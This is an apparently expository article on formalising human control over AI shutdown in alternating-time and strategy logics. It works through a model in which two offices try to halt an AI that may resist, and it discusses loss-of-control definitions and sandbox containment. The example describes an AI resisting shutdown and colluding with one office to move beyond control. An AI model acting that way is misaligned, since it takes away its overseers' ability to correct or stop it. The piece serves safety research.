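# Collective human control of AI as coalition ability in alternating-time and strategy logics

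## What does it mean that a group "has a strategy to ensure" an outcome?

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about whatever the other agents do. Computer scientists developed it around 2000 to specify systems whose parts do not all work toward the same goal, such as processors that share a memory, or a train and the controller of a railway crossing. Strategy logic came later and is more expressive, with formulas that can refer to individual strategies. Both are relevant to AI safety because "people can still shut the system down" is a claim of this kind, in which the people are the group, the shutdown is the outcome, and the AI system is one of the other agents.

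A claim that a group has a strategy to ensure an outcome would need formal support in the research programme called guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, used the name for approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, which outsiders can inspect, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or only a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

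A proof that a system meets its specification is relative to a world model, which may be wrong. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that one should then believe the specification will actually hold with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37 per cent.

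Permanent human disempowerment is one of the fears behind the programme, but most of the paper's examples of specifications are narrower, such as a robot that avoids collisions, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or hardware with a remote kill switch. "People stay in control" could also be a specification, but it is harder to write down.

People have a strategy to ensure that an AI system stops if they can act in a way that makes it stop, whatever the system does. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour by nondeterminism, so that the world model contains a set of possible behaviours for each person and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them. That suits "the robot never injures a bystander", which ought to hold however the bystander moves, but it does not suit control. People may never try to stop the system, so nobody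 can promise that it will stop whatever they do. Requiring only that some course of events ends in a shutdown is too weak, because the shutdown might depend on the AI system's cooperation.

Older temporal logics could express that a property holds on every course of events or that it holds on at least one. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) presents a logic, ATL, for a claim between these two, that a group can ensure the property whatever everyone else does. One of its examples is a memory protocol for a multiprocessor machine, whose designers wanted to rule out deadlock, the situation in which a processor permanently loses access to a memory cell. The older formula for this required only that a processor could eventually read and write if all the processors cooperated, whereas the ATL formula requires that it can do so whatever the other processors do.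 Control engineers had met the same problem. A controller picks some of a machine's transitions, the environment picks the rest, and the machine must never leave a set of safe states. In ATL, this requirement is ⟨⟨control⟩⟩G safe.

### Game structures, strategies and outcomes

ATL formulas are true or false at the states of a concurrent game structure. This is a world model in which several agents act at the same time and their joint choice fixes the next state. It has four ingredients:

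- a finite set of players;
- a finite set of states, with a list of the basic propositions true at each;
- for every player and every state, at least one available action;
- a transition function, which assigns exactly one next state to each state and each combination of available actions, one per player.

A player can be anything whose behaviour the model does not fix, whether or not it has a mind or a purpose. A ministry, an AI system and the weather can therefore all be players in the same sense.

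A strategy for a player is a rule that assigns an available action to every possible history, where a history is the finite sequence of states up to the present. A coalition is any set of players, even if they don't know of one another, and a joint strategy gives one strategy to each member. Given a starting state q, the outcomes of a joint strategy for coalition C are all the infinite sequences of states that begin at q and can arise when the members of C follow their strategies at every step and the other players take any available actions.

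The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ is true at state q if C has a joint strategy under which φ holds at the next state of every outcome. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ is true at q if C has a joint strategy under which every outcome reaches a φ-state, now or later. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ is true at q if C has a joint strategy under which φ holds at the present state and at every later state of every outcome. There is also an "until" operator, of which F is a special case.

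The order of "there is a joint strategy" and "in every outcome" does most of the work. Alur and colleagues explain it as a game between two imaginary opponents. In each round a protagonist picks actions for all the members of C, and an antagonist then picks actions for everybody else. So the antagonist always replies to a choice already on the table. Ability in ATL is therefore worst-case ability: the plan has to work even against opponents who have read it. (It also follows that one protagonist chooses for the whole coalition, which is a generous way to model a committee.)

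Two extreme coalitions recover the older logics. The empty coalition controls nothing, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Gφ means that φ holds always, on every path. The coalition of all players controls everything, and it can ensure a goal just in case some path achieves it. Formulas can also nest. In a small model of a railway crossing, with a train and a gate controller as players, Alur and colleagues verify this one:

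⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((outside ∧ ¬permission) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G outside)

On every path, whenever the train is outside the gate without permission to enter, the controller can keep it outside forever. ATL requires a coalition operator directly before each X, F or G. The larger language ATL* drops that requirement and allows goals such as "either only finitely many requests arrive or infinitely many grants follow".

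Marc Pauly's coalition logic, from the same years, is the one-step case. It has a single kind of ability formula, which amounts to ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang 2026) defines this formula as true when C has a joint action such that, for every joint action of the remaining players, the resulting state satisfies φ. The definition involves no histories or long-run strategies, so the laws of ability are easiest to see in this logic.

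### The two-office example

Two public offices share the power to shut down an AI system. A shutdown takes effect only if both offices choose the same shutdown window, A or B. The players are office 1, office 2 and the AI. The states are *run* (the system is operating), *halt* (it has stopped) and *lost* (it is beyond the offices' control).

At *run*, each office chooses *wait*, A or B, and at the same time the AI chooses *comply* or *resist*. These choices determine the next state as follows.

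| Offices' choices at *run* | AI complies | AI resists |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A) or (B, B) | *halt* | *halt* |
| any other pair | *run* | *lost* |

The states *halt* and *lost* are permanent. Each player has just one action there, which changes nothing.

At *run* there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 joint choices. Four of them lead to *halt*, seven back to *run* and seven to *lost*. The top row of the table is a strong assumption, since it makes resistance useless against a matched shutdown. If a resisting AI could turn (A, A) and (B, B) into *lost* as well, the offices would have no strategy to ensure *halt*, and the modeller could not tell from the logic that the more hopeful table was wrong.

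### Working backwards from *halt*

Alur and colleagues' backward computation shows whether the two offices can ensure that the system stops. Listing strategies would not work, because each strategy has to cover infinitely many histories. The computation is built from one operation, called Pre. Given a coalition C and a set of states S, Pre(C, S) is the set of states at which C has a joint action that puts the next state inside S, whatever the other players do. To find where ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ is true, the computation starts with the states that satisfy φ, adds every state in Pre of the current set, and repeats until a pass adds no new states.

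The computation for ⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩F *halt* starts with the set {*halt*}. The two offices can force the next state into this set from *halt*, which leads only to itself, and from *run*, where the pair (A, A) leads to *halt* under both *comply* and *resist*. So the set grows to {*run*, *halt*}. The second pass adds nothing, because the only remaining state, *lost*, leads only to itself, and the computation stops. The formula is true at *run* and *halt* and false at *lost*.

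The method finds exactly the states from which the coalition can force play to the goal. Each pass adds only states from which the coalition can force play into the set built by the previous pass, so from any state in the final set it can reach the goal in a bounded number of steps. From a state outside the final set, whatever joint action the coalition chooses, the other players have a reply that keeps play outside, and they can keep replying this way forever. The computation takes time linear in the size of the structure.

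It also yields a strategy, which is to take the joint action that brought the current state into the set. At *run*, both offices choose A. This strategy depends only on the current state. ATL also allows strategies that depend on the whole history, but Alur and colleagues note that coalitions gain nothing from the extra memory on finite structures. The offices must still act in the first round. Only two of their nine possible pairs of choices in that round guarantee a halt, because after any other pair the AI can resist and the next state is *lost*.

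Office 1 cannot force *halt* alone. If it waits, no halt can follow, and if it chooses A or B, office 2 can prevent the halt by waiting or choosing the other option. Pre({1}, {*halt*}) is therefore just {*halt*}, so the computation stops without adding any states, and ⟨⟨{1}⟩⟩F *halt* is false at *run*.

But Office 1 and the AI can together ensure *lost* in a single step. Office 1 waits, which prevents the offices' choices from matching, and the AI resists. Office 2 has no action that changes the result.

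For G, we work in the other direction. We start with all the states that satisfy φ and remove those where the coalition cannot force the next state to stay in the set. For ⟨⟨{1}⟩⟩G ¬*lost*, the starting set is {*run*, *halt*}. We remove *run* because office 2 can wait while the AI resists, which leaves only *halt*. Here are the results of the same computations at *run* for every coalition of interest. Office 2 is interchangeable with office 1.

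| Coalition | F *halt* | F *lost* | G ¬*halt* | G ¬*lost* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| office 1 | no | no | yes | no |
| the AI | no | no | no | yes |
| offices 1 and 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| office 1 and the AI | no | yes | yes | yes |
| all three | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each office has a veto, because it can prevent a halt on its own by waiting forever. As its row shows, the AI cannot ensure *lost*, since the offices might both choose A. But Wang warns that a system's inability to guarantee harm is not a complete safety guarantee, because some joint choices may still lead to harm. In the example, harm occurs after one round in which both offices wait and the AI resists.

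### Two laws of ability

If a coalition has a "yes" in one column of the table, every coalition that contains it also has a "yes" in that column. This is the first general law: if C is part of D, then D can ensure whatever C can ensure.

If a coalition C has a joint strategy that ensures φ, then so does any larger coalition D that contains C. The members of C keep their strategy, and the additional members of D can use any strategy at all. Every outcome of this enlarged joint strategy is also an outcome of the original one, which already allowed for anything the additional members might do. Since φ holds on all the original outcomes, it holds on these. In the example, offices 1 and 2 ensure a halt by both choosing A, whether the AI complies or resists. If the AI joins the coalition with the strategy "always resist", only the case where it resists remains, and that case still ends in *halt*.

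In these logics, adding members to a coalition never reduces its ability. This will sound false to many people, since larger groups often manage less. Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, discuss the proverb about too many cooks and answer that ability in these logics is "ontic", meaning that an action can be available to a coalition that does not know of it, does not want to take it or would break the law by taking it. The cooks in the proverb get in each other's way, whereas the added members in the proof can stand aside. The answer is correct, but it also means that adding everyone else on earth to the two offices could never lower the coalition's formal ability, however badly they would work together.

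The second law concerns disjoint coalitions, which have no members in common. If C can ensure φ and D can ensure ψ, then C and D together can ensure both φ and ψ. To prove this, let each coalition follow a joint strategy that ensures its formula. Because no player belongs to both coalitions, the two strategies combine into one joint strategy. Every outcome of the combined strategy is an outcome of both C's strategy and D's, so it satisfies both φ and ψ.

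In the example, neither office 1 nor the AI can ensure *lost* alone, but together they can. By waiting, office 1 can ensure that the next state is not *halt*, and by resisting, the AI can ensure that it is not *run*. If both do so, *lost* is the only state left. Their abilities can also combine to produce a good outcome. If office 1 waits for ever and the AI complies for ever, the system stays at *run*.

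The coalitions must be disjoint. Offices 1 and 2 can ensure that the next state is *halt*, and office 1 and the AI can ensure that it is *lost*, but all three together cannot ensure both, because one goal requires office 1 to choose a window and the other requires it to wait. Under this condition, both laws hold in every concurrent game structure, because ability in ATL requires only that a suitable joint strategy exists. They can fail under a stricter notion of ability that also requires members who cannot communicate to arrive at matching strategies.

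If C can ensure φ, the players outside C cannot ensure that φ fails, since otherwise everyone together could ensure a contradiction. So a proof that the two offices can ensure a halt also shows that the AI cannot ensure that no halt occurs.

The converse does not hold in general, because the others may be unable to prevent φ even when C cannot ensure it. Wang proves this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins agree. The two-office example becomes a similar game if *wait* is removed as an option. Office 1 then cannot ensure *halt*, because office 2 may choose the other window. But office 2 and the AI cannot ensure the absence of *halt* either, because office 1 may choose the same window as office 2. An argument from "the AI cannot force this" to "people can prevent it" therefore needs an additional premise.

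In coalition logic, the combination law is one of Pauly's axioms. Li and Ju list four others besides those of propositional logic: a coalition that can ensure two things at once can ensure each of them, no coalition can ensure a contradiction, every coalition can ensure anything trivially true, and all players together can ensure anything that is not certain to fail. Together with two rules of inference, these axioms are complete, meaning that every principle that holds at all states of all such one-step models can be derived from them. For example, the law about larger coalitions follows from the combination law when the added players' goal is something trivially true.

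### Three assumptions, and what they imply about people

The laws depend on the assumptions built into the models. Li and Ju argue that three assumptions in the definition of a concurrent game structure are too strong: every coalition always has an available joint action, agents' choices are independent of one another, and a joint action of all the agents has exactly one outcome. All three matter when the model describes people facing an AI system.

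The assumption that everyone always has an action is the most harmless. In rock-paper-scissors, a player has no action left once somebody has won. The usual repair is to let finished states loop, with "do nothing" as the only action, and Li and Ju grant that this does not seem to cause a problem. The two-office example uses the same device at *halt* and *lost*. When the players are people, this means they have an action in every state, even one in which the offices no longer exist. Oddly, the formula ⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩G *lost* then holds at *lost*, so the offices formally "have a strategy to ensure" that the system stays out of reach. In the weaker logic that Li and Ju propose, a coalition with no available action can ensure nothing, which is closer to how we ordinarily describe people who have lost control.

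Independence is more serious. It requires that any action open to one agent can be combined with any action open to another. Li and Ju describe a room with two people and one chair, where either person can sit but not both. In another of their examples, Adam and Bob are shut in a laboratory with one gas mask and a damaged container of toxic gas that might soon leak. Each can ensure his own survival by putting on the mask, but together they cannot ensure that both survive. The combination law fails here, while the law about larger coalitions still holds. For AI oversight, independence means that no office can use up what another office needs at the same moment, such as a technical team, a court or the only working console. It also means that the AI cannot take an option away from people in the same step in which they use it.

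One can try to keep the independence assumption by treating actions as attempts, so that both people can *try* to sit. Li and Ju object that availability then becomes trivial, since everyone can try anything, and that the result of two clashing attempts is often not settled. Their first point seems less damaging for a safety model than for a theory of agency. The two-office example already treats the choice of a window as an attempt, which fails if the other office does not match it, and the transition table records the failure. But the modeller still has to specify correctly who can block whom, entry by entry in the table. Li and Ju report that they know of no natural way to imitate the failure of independence inside the standard logic, although they sketch a way to imitate the failure of each of the other two assumptions.

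The last assumption is determinism, which means that once all the players have chosen, the next state is fixed. Determinism fails when two people throw dice, or when a vase on a tilting table may or may not fall. In a model of AI control, it means that a shutdown signal always arrives and that the hardware always responds to it. The standard remedy is to add a player called nature, who chooses whatever chance decides. Li and Ju find it strange to say that nature acts to break a vase that people have thrown out of a window, but they accept that adding nature leaves the logic essentially unchanged.

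For a safety claim, the philosophical oddity matters less than whether nature counts as an opponent or as a member of the coalition. If nature is an opponent, a shutdown signal that fails once in a million attempts leaves the two offices unable to ensure a halt, because ATL requires success on every outcome. If nature is in the coalition, the offices can ensure a halt by ATL's standard even if the signal fails nearly every time. Neither answer is much use to a regulator. Guaranteed-safe AI, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, accepts upper bounds on the probability of failure, but ATL in its original form cannot express them because it has no probabilities.

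## How can "people keep control of the AI" be written as a formula?

Nobody seems to have published an ATL formula for human control of AI and verified it in a model. *Human-Artificial Interaction in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) mentions concurrent game structures and ATL as tools for describing people and AI systems together. According to the paper, the logics would need to be adapted for human agents, who may follow several strategies at once. Wang's formulas cover what an AI system cannot force, but they don't determine what people can do. The formulas for human control below are therefore new and written for the two-office example.

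Let H stand for the two offices, and φ for ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *halt*, the claim that the offices can ensure a halt whatever the AI does. The backward computation showed that φ is true at *run* and *halt* and false at *lost*.

### Definitions in use

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition of loss of control in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which concerns people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code is voluntary, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

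"Shut down" translates directly, as φ. "Modify" and "direct" translate the same way if the world model has the right labels. If *patched* is true wherever the system runs with a given correction, then ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *patched* means the offices can ensure the correction. A full translation would be a long conjunction, with one ability formula for every correction and instruction that people might want. "Reliably" can only mean "on every outcome" in ATL, which is stricter than most regulators would be. "Losing" means having the ability at one moment and lacking it at a later one. The danger of losing control can be written as φ ∧ ⟨⟨N⟩⟩F¬φ, where N is the set of all players. This formula is true when the offices have the power now and some course of events takes it away, as is the case at *run*.

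The Code's definition also lists possible causes, such as deception and self-replication. The formula φ does not represent these causes, but it accounts for every action the AI has in the model, whatever the reason behind it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a different definition. Its loss-of-control scenarios have two parts: an AI system, or several of them, runs "outside of anyone's control", and winning that control back would be "extremely costly or impossible". If control means the ability to halt the system, "outside of anyone's control" seems to require a separate check for every possible group of people. But larger coalitions can do whatever smaller ones can, so it is enough to check the group of all people. In the example that group is H, and the phrase becomes ¬φ. (Whether humanity has any seat from which it could act is another matter.)

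Regaining control is harder to translate. The phrase "no clear path to regaining control" appears in the January 2025 edition of the Safety Report, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, and in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compare many definitions of loss of control and find that they disagree on whether control can be regained. The EU Code does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible, whereas the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus suggest that recovery may be impossible or extremely difficult.

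If "a path to regaining control" means that the offices can ensure that they get the power back, the formula is ⟨⟨H⟩⟩Fφ, which is equivalent to φ. If the offices can force play to a state where they can ensure a halt, they can already ensure a halt by forcing play to that state and then carrying out the halt. On this reading, a group that has lost control never has a guaranteed way back, so the second half of the definition adds nothing to the first.

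The phrase adds something only if it means that no course of events restores people's control, even with luck or the AI's help. This is written ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬φ. The formula holds at *lost* in the two-office example, because *lost* is permanent. If the AI could instead choose at *lost* to return to *run*, φ would still be false at *lost*, since the AI need not return, but ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬φ would be false too. People would then have lost control and could regain it only if the AI let them.

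ATL cannot express "extremely costly" because it attaches no numerical weights to actions. This gap matters because *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its taxonomy on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Stix and colleagues use a similar boundary. Their "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while their "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They place scenarios on two axes, persistence and severity. ATL can express some aspects of persistence, as the two formulas for regaining control show, but it cannot express severity unless the modeller labels the states with the harm done in them.

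### Control as setting and getting goals

Most of these definitions of loss of control do not define control itself. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that this leaves the problem undefined. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states.

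The second half of the definition is close to ATL. A set of desired states corresponds to a proposition γ that is true in exactly those states, and "C can reliably achieve it" becomes ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fγ. A goal is a foregone conclusion if every course of events reaches it, so excluding such goals adds the condition ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Fγ. For the offices and the goal *halt*, both conditions hold at *run* because the offices can ensure a halt, but no halt occurs if they wait forever and the AI is compliant.

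The extra condition also rules out the offices' merely formal ability to ensure, at *lost*, that the system stays lost. Chin and colleagues' definition does not count that ability as control. The AI is not in control at *lost* either, since it too has only one action there. This fits their claim that people can lose control without an AI gaining it.

Setting goals has no such translation, because whoever writes an ATL formula has already picked the goal, and no operator represents a group deciding on one. The nearest substitute is a conjunction with one ability formula for each goal the group might set. Chin and colleagues also require a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, enough capacity to handle disturbances (which they call requisite variety), and sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts. An ability formula tests capacity, because the strategy has to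 work against everything the other players can do. It assumes the loop and the agreement, because ATL's players see the current state and one imaginary protagonist chooses for the whole group.

Chin and colleagues care whether people can get what they want, and do not require them to have control *over* an AI system. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook. People may likewise have an off switch and still be unable to get what they want. *The Law of Stop* (2026) similarly observes that, in the legal literature, Crootof, Kaminski and Price list halting the machine as only one of many roles for a human overseer, along with correcting errors and bearing responsibility.

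### Four candidates

The power to halt is still the easiest part of control to formalise, and there are several ways to require that it lasts. The table gives four candidate formulas and their truth values at *run*.

| Name | Formula | Meaning | At *run* |
|---|---|---|---|
| power now | φ | the offices can ensure a halt | true |
| power on every path | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Gφ | the offices keep that ability whatever anyone does | false |
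| power the AI cannot remove | ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F¬φ | the AI has no strategy that ends the ability | true |
| power kept while running | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(*run* ∧ φ) | the offices can keep the system running and keep the ability to halt it | false |

The formula for power on every path is false because the offices may do nothing in a round when the AI resists, which leads to *lost*, where φ is false. To make the formula true, we would have to replace every *lost* in the transition table with *run* or *halt*, so that the offices would keep their power whatever mistakes they made.

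The Singapore Consensus notes that loss of control could also result from deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic AI systems. Power on every path is false in any world model where people are free to make such a decision and cannot reverse it. It may be a reasonable specification for hardware, but it is too strong as an account of being in control, because we don't ordinarily say that people lack control of something merely because they could give it away.

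"The AI cannot remove people's power to stop it" looks like a better compromise because it permits human mistakes and addresses the threat people worry about, but under the example's assumptions it is no stronger than φ. It is true in the example because φ fails only at *lost*, which the AI cannot force alone.

### Why "the AI cannot remove it" adds nothing

If *halt* is permanent and every player can see the current state, then φ and ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F¬φ have the same truth value at every state.

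If φ is false at some state, then F¬φ is already true there, because F covers the present as well as the future. Any strategy of the AI therefore ensures F¬φ, so ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F¬φ is false at that state. It follows that if the AI cannot remove the offices' power, the offices have that power now.

Suppose instead that φ is true. Then the offices have a joint strategy that reaches *halt* on every outcome, and following it keeps φ true throughout. Before the halt, φ holds at each state because the rest of the strategy ensures a halt from there. After the halt, φ holds because the system stays halted. If the AI had a strategy to ensure F¬φ, playing the two strategies against each other would produce a path on which φ always holds and at some point fails, which is impossible. So the AI has no such strategy, which completes the proof.

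In the second half of the proof, the offices preserve their power by using it. They halt the system, and from then on "the offices can ensure that the system is halted" is true forever. The same argument shows that ⟨⟨H⟩⟩Gφ, "the offices can always keep the power to halt", is equivalent to φ. The argument still works if other players outside H help the AI.

Both assumptions matter. Suppose a halted system always restarts one step later, out of the offices' reach, so that *halt* leads to *lost*. φ is still true at *run*, because the offices can bring about a halt. But an AI that always resists now ensures *lost*, either directly or after a brief halt, so it can remove the offices' power. Perfect information matters at the intermediate states because a plan may rely on what the offices learned earlier, and standard versions of the logic do not carry that memory over when we evaluate φ afresh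 at a later state.

Because of this equivalence, proving in a model like this one that "the AI cannot take away our ability to shut it down" shows only that a shutdown begun now would work. Anyone who commissions such a proof could mistake it for a guarantee about the future.

### Keeping the system and the power to stop it

Power kept while running does not have this defect, because the offices cannot satisfy it by halting the system. The formula is false at *run*. If the AI resists, the offices can be sure of keeping their power only through a matched shutdown, which ends the run. No pair of choices therefore guarantees even one more round in which the system runs and the offices could still stop it.

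This is why the formula comes closer to what people mean by control. We would not say that a driver controls a car if her brakes worked only at the moment she set off, so that she had to choose then between never leaving and never being able to stop. People build AI systems to use them, and oversight is supposed to continue while they are in use.

Writers on the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI system that people can safely turn off, ask for something similar. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the usual conditions: the system turns off safely when someone activates the shutdown mechanism, it does not try to block or force that activation, and it pursues its objectives effectively the rest of the time. A machine that is permanently off would meet the first condition but fail the third.

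Dependence on AI is another reason to care about continued use. The 2026 Safety Report distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. In the passive case, φ may stay true throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that once AI has spread through infrastructure, control can become difficult even if shutdown remains possible, because effective intervention may require coordinated action and independent alternatives. If a hospital system cannot run without the AI, its operators will put off halting it, so a power they can keep only by halting it immediately is of little use to them. The modeller can represent part of this problem by changing the goal from *halt* to *halt* ∧ *supplied*, where *supplied* means that essential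 services continue.

Power kept while running becomes true if we make one change to the transition table, so that the system stays at *run* when both offices wait, even if the AI resists. The offices can then wait for as long as they like, and at every step they could still choose A together. Power on every path remains false, because a mismatched attempt at shutdown can still end in *lost*. A group can also have power on every path without power kept while running. If a system halts by itself after one round whatever anyone does, the offices never lose φ, but they cannot keep the system running.

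Even this formula requires only that the system run, and a running system may be useless. Replacing *run* with *useful* makes the formula very hard to satisfy, because an AI that chooses its actions freely can usually refuse to work, however the offices are arranged. A guarantee of usefulness therefore needs some assumption about what the AI will do, and strategy logic is better suited to stating such an assumption.

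### Ensuring an outcome and settling a matter either way

The problem with *run* is that the offices can end it but cannot continue it. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, classifies a coalition's power over a proposition by whether the coalition can ensure the proposition and whether it can ensure the negation. The classification uses coalition logic, so it covers only power over the next state. A coalition with *full control* can ensure either the proposition or its negation. With *positive determination* it can ensure only the proposition, with *adverse determination* only the negation, and with *full inability* neither.

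An ordinary veto is adverse determination, since each member of a board that requires unanimity can block a motion but cannot pass one alone. Wang's example of positive determination is an emergency stop that any of several monitors can trigger. Each monitor can guarantee a shutdown, but none can guarantee that it won't happen, because another might trigger it.

Applied to the next state after *run*, the classification gives the following table.

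| Coalition | *halt* | *run* | *lost* |
|---|---|---|---|
| office 1 | adverse determination | full inability | full inability |
| the AI | full inability | adverse determination | adverse determination |
| offices 1 and 2 | full control | adverse determination | adverse determination |
| office 1 and the AI | adverse determination | full control | full control |

The two offices together have full control over whether the system halts in the next step. Either office together with the AI has full control over whether it keeps running. For example, office 1 can wait while the AI either complies or resists. People therefore need the AI's cooperation to keep the system in use under oversight, and adding a third office with the same powers would not change that.

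Whenever a coalition has full control over a proposition, everybody outside it has full inability, since nobody can prevent what the others can ensure. The converse fails in general, as it does for the ability to ensure a single outcome. Suppose that in each round the AI guards one of the two windows, and a shutdown works only in the unguarded one. The AI then has full inability over the next halt. It cannot ensure a halt, because the offices might wait, and it cannot prevent one, because they might pick the unguarded window. But the offices cannot ensure a halt either. Wang shows that the two conditions are equivalent under the stronger assumption that whenever one side cannot force an outcome, the other side can force its opposite, which is characteristic of determined two-player zero-sum games.

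Wang proposes full inability as a standard for containing AI. Under this standard, an AI subsystem must be unable to force a breach of its sandbox and also unable to guarantee that no breach occurs, because it could use that second ability as leverage. The worry is reasonable because in the example, by complying, the AI can guarantee that the next state is not *lost*, and the offices have no other way to get that guarantee while keeping the system running.

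Full inability gives strange results as a criterion for breaches, though. In a perfect sandbox, where no breach is possible, the AI can trivially "ensure" that there is none, so the sandbox fails the test. A worse sandbox can pass if some careless third party can cause a breach whatever the AI does. The standard makes more sense for matters that people want to be able to decide either way, such as whether the system halts. The AI in the two-office example does have full inability over halting.

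A verifier could also check full inability without an agreed definition of an event such as "shutdown", by checking a narrow definition and a wide one. If the AI has full inability over both, it has full inability over every definition in between. This is because if it could ensure an intermediate event, it could ensure the wider one, which includes it, and if it could prevent the intermediate event, it could prevent the narrower one.

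### What an AI's inability does and does not rule out

Wang's *A Logic of Inability* introduces a separate operator for plain inability, ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ. The operator adds no expressive power to coalition logic, but it makes explicit some laws that are easy to get wrong in a safety specification.

One law is that if a coalition cannot ensure a weak goal, it cannot ensure any stronger goal that implies it. So if a coalition cannot ensure that some kind of harm occurs, it cannot ensure any particular kind of harm.

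The reverse inference fails. At *run*, the AI can resist and so ensure that the next state is either *halt* or *lost*, but it cannot ensure which. Wang calls this coarse-grained control, meaning that a coalition can guarantee that something from a list will happen without being able to choose which item. Even if an auditor checks a list of catastrophes one by one and finds that the AI can force none of them, the AI may still be able to guarantee that one of them happens. The specification should therefore name the disjunction of the catastrophes.

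With conjunctions, the risk concerns what the humans can ensure. A coalition may be able to ensure each of two things but not both. In the modified example where waiting is safe, the offices can keep the system running and they can halt it, but they cannot do both in the same step. Separate proofs that people can get the benefits of an AI system and that they can avoid its dangers therefore do not prove that they can do both at once.

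### When each agent owns certain variables

Another tradition in logic starts from two-sided control. In the coalition logic of propositional control, which van der Hoek and Wooldridge introduced in 2005, each agent owns certain propositional variables and can set them to true or false. In *On Logics of Strategic Ability based on Propositional Control*, Belardinelli and Herzig identify three assumptions behind this: every variable has an owner, no variable has two owners, and the owner may choose any combination of values for its variables at any time. They interpret ATL in models of this kind.

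These models are appealing because they describe who holds which switch. We could give each office two variables, one for whether it acts and one for which window it has selected, and give the AI a variable for whether it resists. *Halt* would then be a compound formula, true if both offices act and have selected the same window. It could not be a basic variable, because in these models a coalition controls a variable only if exactly one of its members does, and neither office controls the halt alone.

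The assumptions also rule out coarse-grained control over basic variables. Under them, a coalition that can ensure "p or q" either can ensure p or can ensure q. Belardinelli and Herzig find such principles too restrictive, and give the example of someone who can throw a coin onto a chessboard but can't choose whether it lands on a white square or a black one.

The more serious limitation for AI control is that these models can describe a division of powers but not the loss of a power or an irreversible change. Since owners can reset their variables at will, any state can follow any other in a single step. Belardinelli and Herzig prove that ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fψ is then equivalent to "ψ is true now, or C can ensure it in the next state". The offices could undo a halt in the next round, the state *lost* could not be permanent, and an agent that owns a switch would own it forever. Belardinelli and Herzig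 also study weaker models in which variables may lack an owner and owners may face restrictions on what they can do. With such restrictions, a switch could stop working once the system is *lost*, and we would again have to evaluate ability formulas state by state to find out who still has control.

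## What does strategy logic say that alternating-time logic cannot?

ATL formulas name coalitions but not strategies. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *halt* is true if the two offices have some joint strategy that works, but the rest of the formula cannot refer back to that strategy or describe what the AI will do. *Strategy Logic* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, 2007) lets formulas quantify over strategies in games where two players take turns. *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) extends this to concurrent game structures with any number of agents. Checking formulas in either version takes much more computation than in ATL. The formulas below follow the 2011 version in slightly simpler notation.

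The language has variables for strategies, the quantifiers ∃x ("there is a strategy x") and ∀x ("for every strategy x"), and bindings such as (1,x), which assigns strategy x to office 1. In this notation ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *halt* becomes:

∃x ∃y ∀z (1,x)(2,y)(AI,z) F *halt*

There are strategies x and y such that, for every strategy z, the system halts if office 1 follows x, office 2 follows y and the AI follows z. Once every agent has a strategy, only one course of events is possible, so the formula doesn't need to mention outcomes separately. The formula is true at *run* because x and y can both be "always choose A". Every ATL ability formula translates the same way, with ∃ for the coalition's strategies and ∀ for everyone else's. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (Jha, Belardinelli and Toni, 2019) uses this pattern to state that one side in a debate has a winning strategy.

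In strategy logic, two agents can share a strategy variable. If we bind both offices to x, they follow the same strategy, and since they see the same history, they always make the same choice. They can still both wait, but they can no longer pick different windows.

One strategy can also serve several goals. Chatterjee and colleagues give a formula in which the same strategy of player 1 must achieve one goal with one partner strategy and a second goal with another, and they note that ATL* cannot express it. Here is a formula of this type for the two offices:

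∃x ∃y (∃z (1,x)(2,y)(AI,z) G *run* ∧ ∃z (1,x)(2,y)(AI,z) F *halt*)

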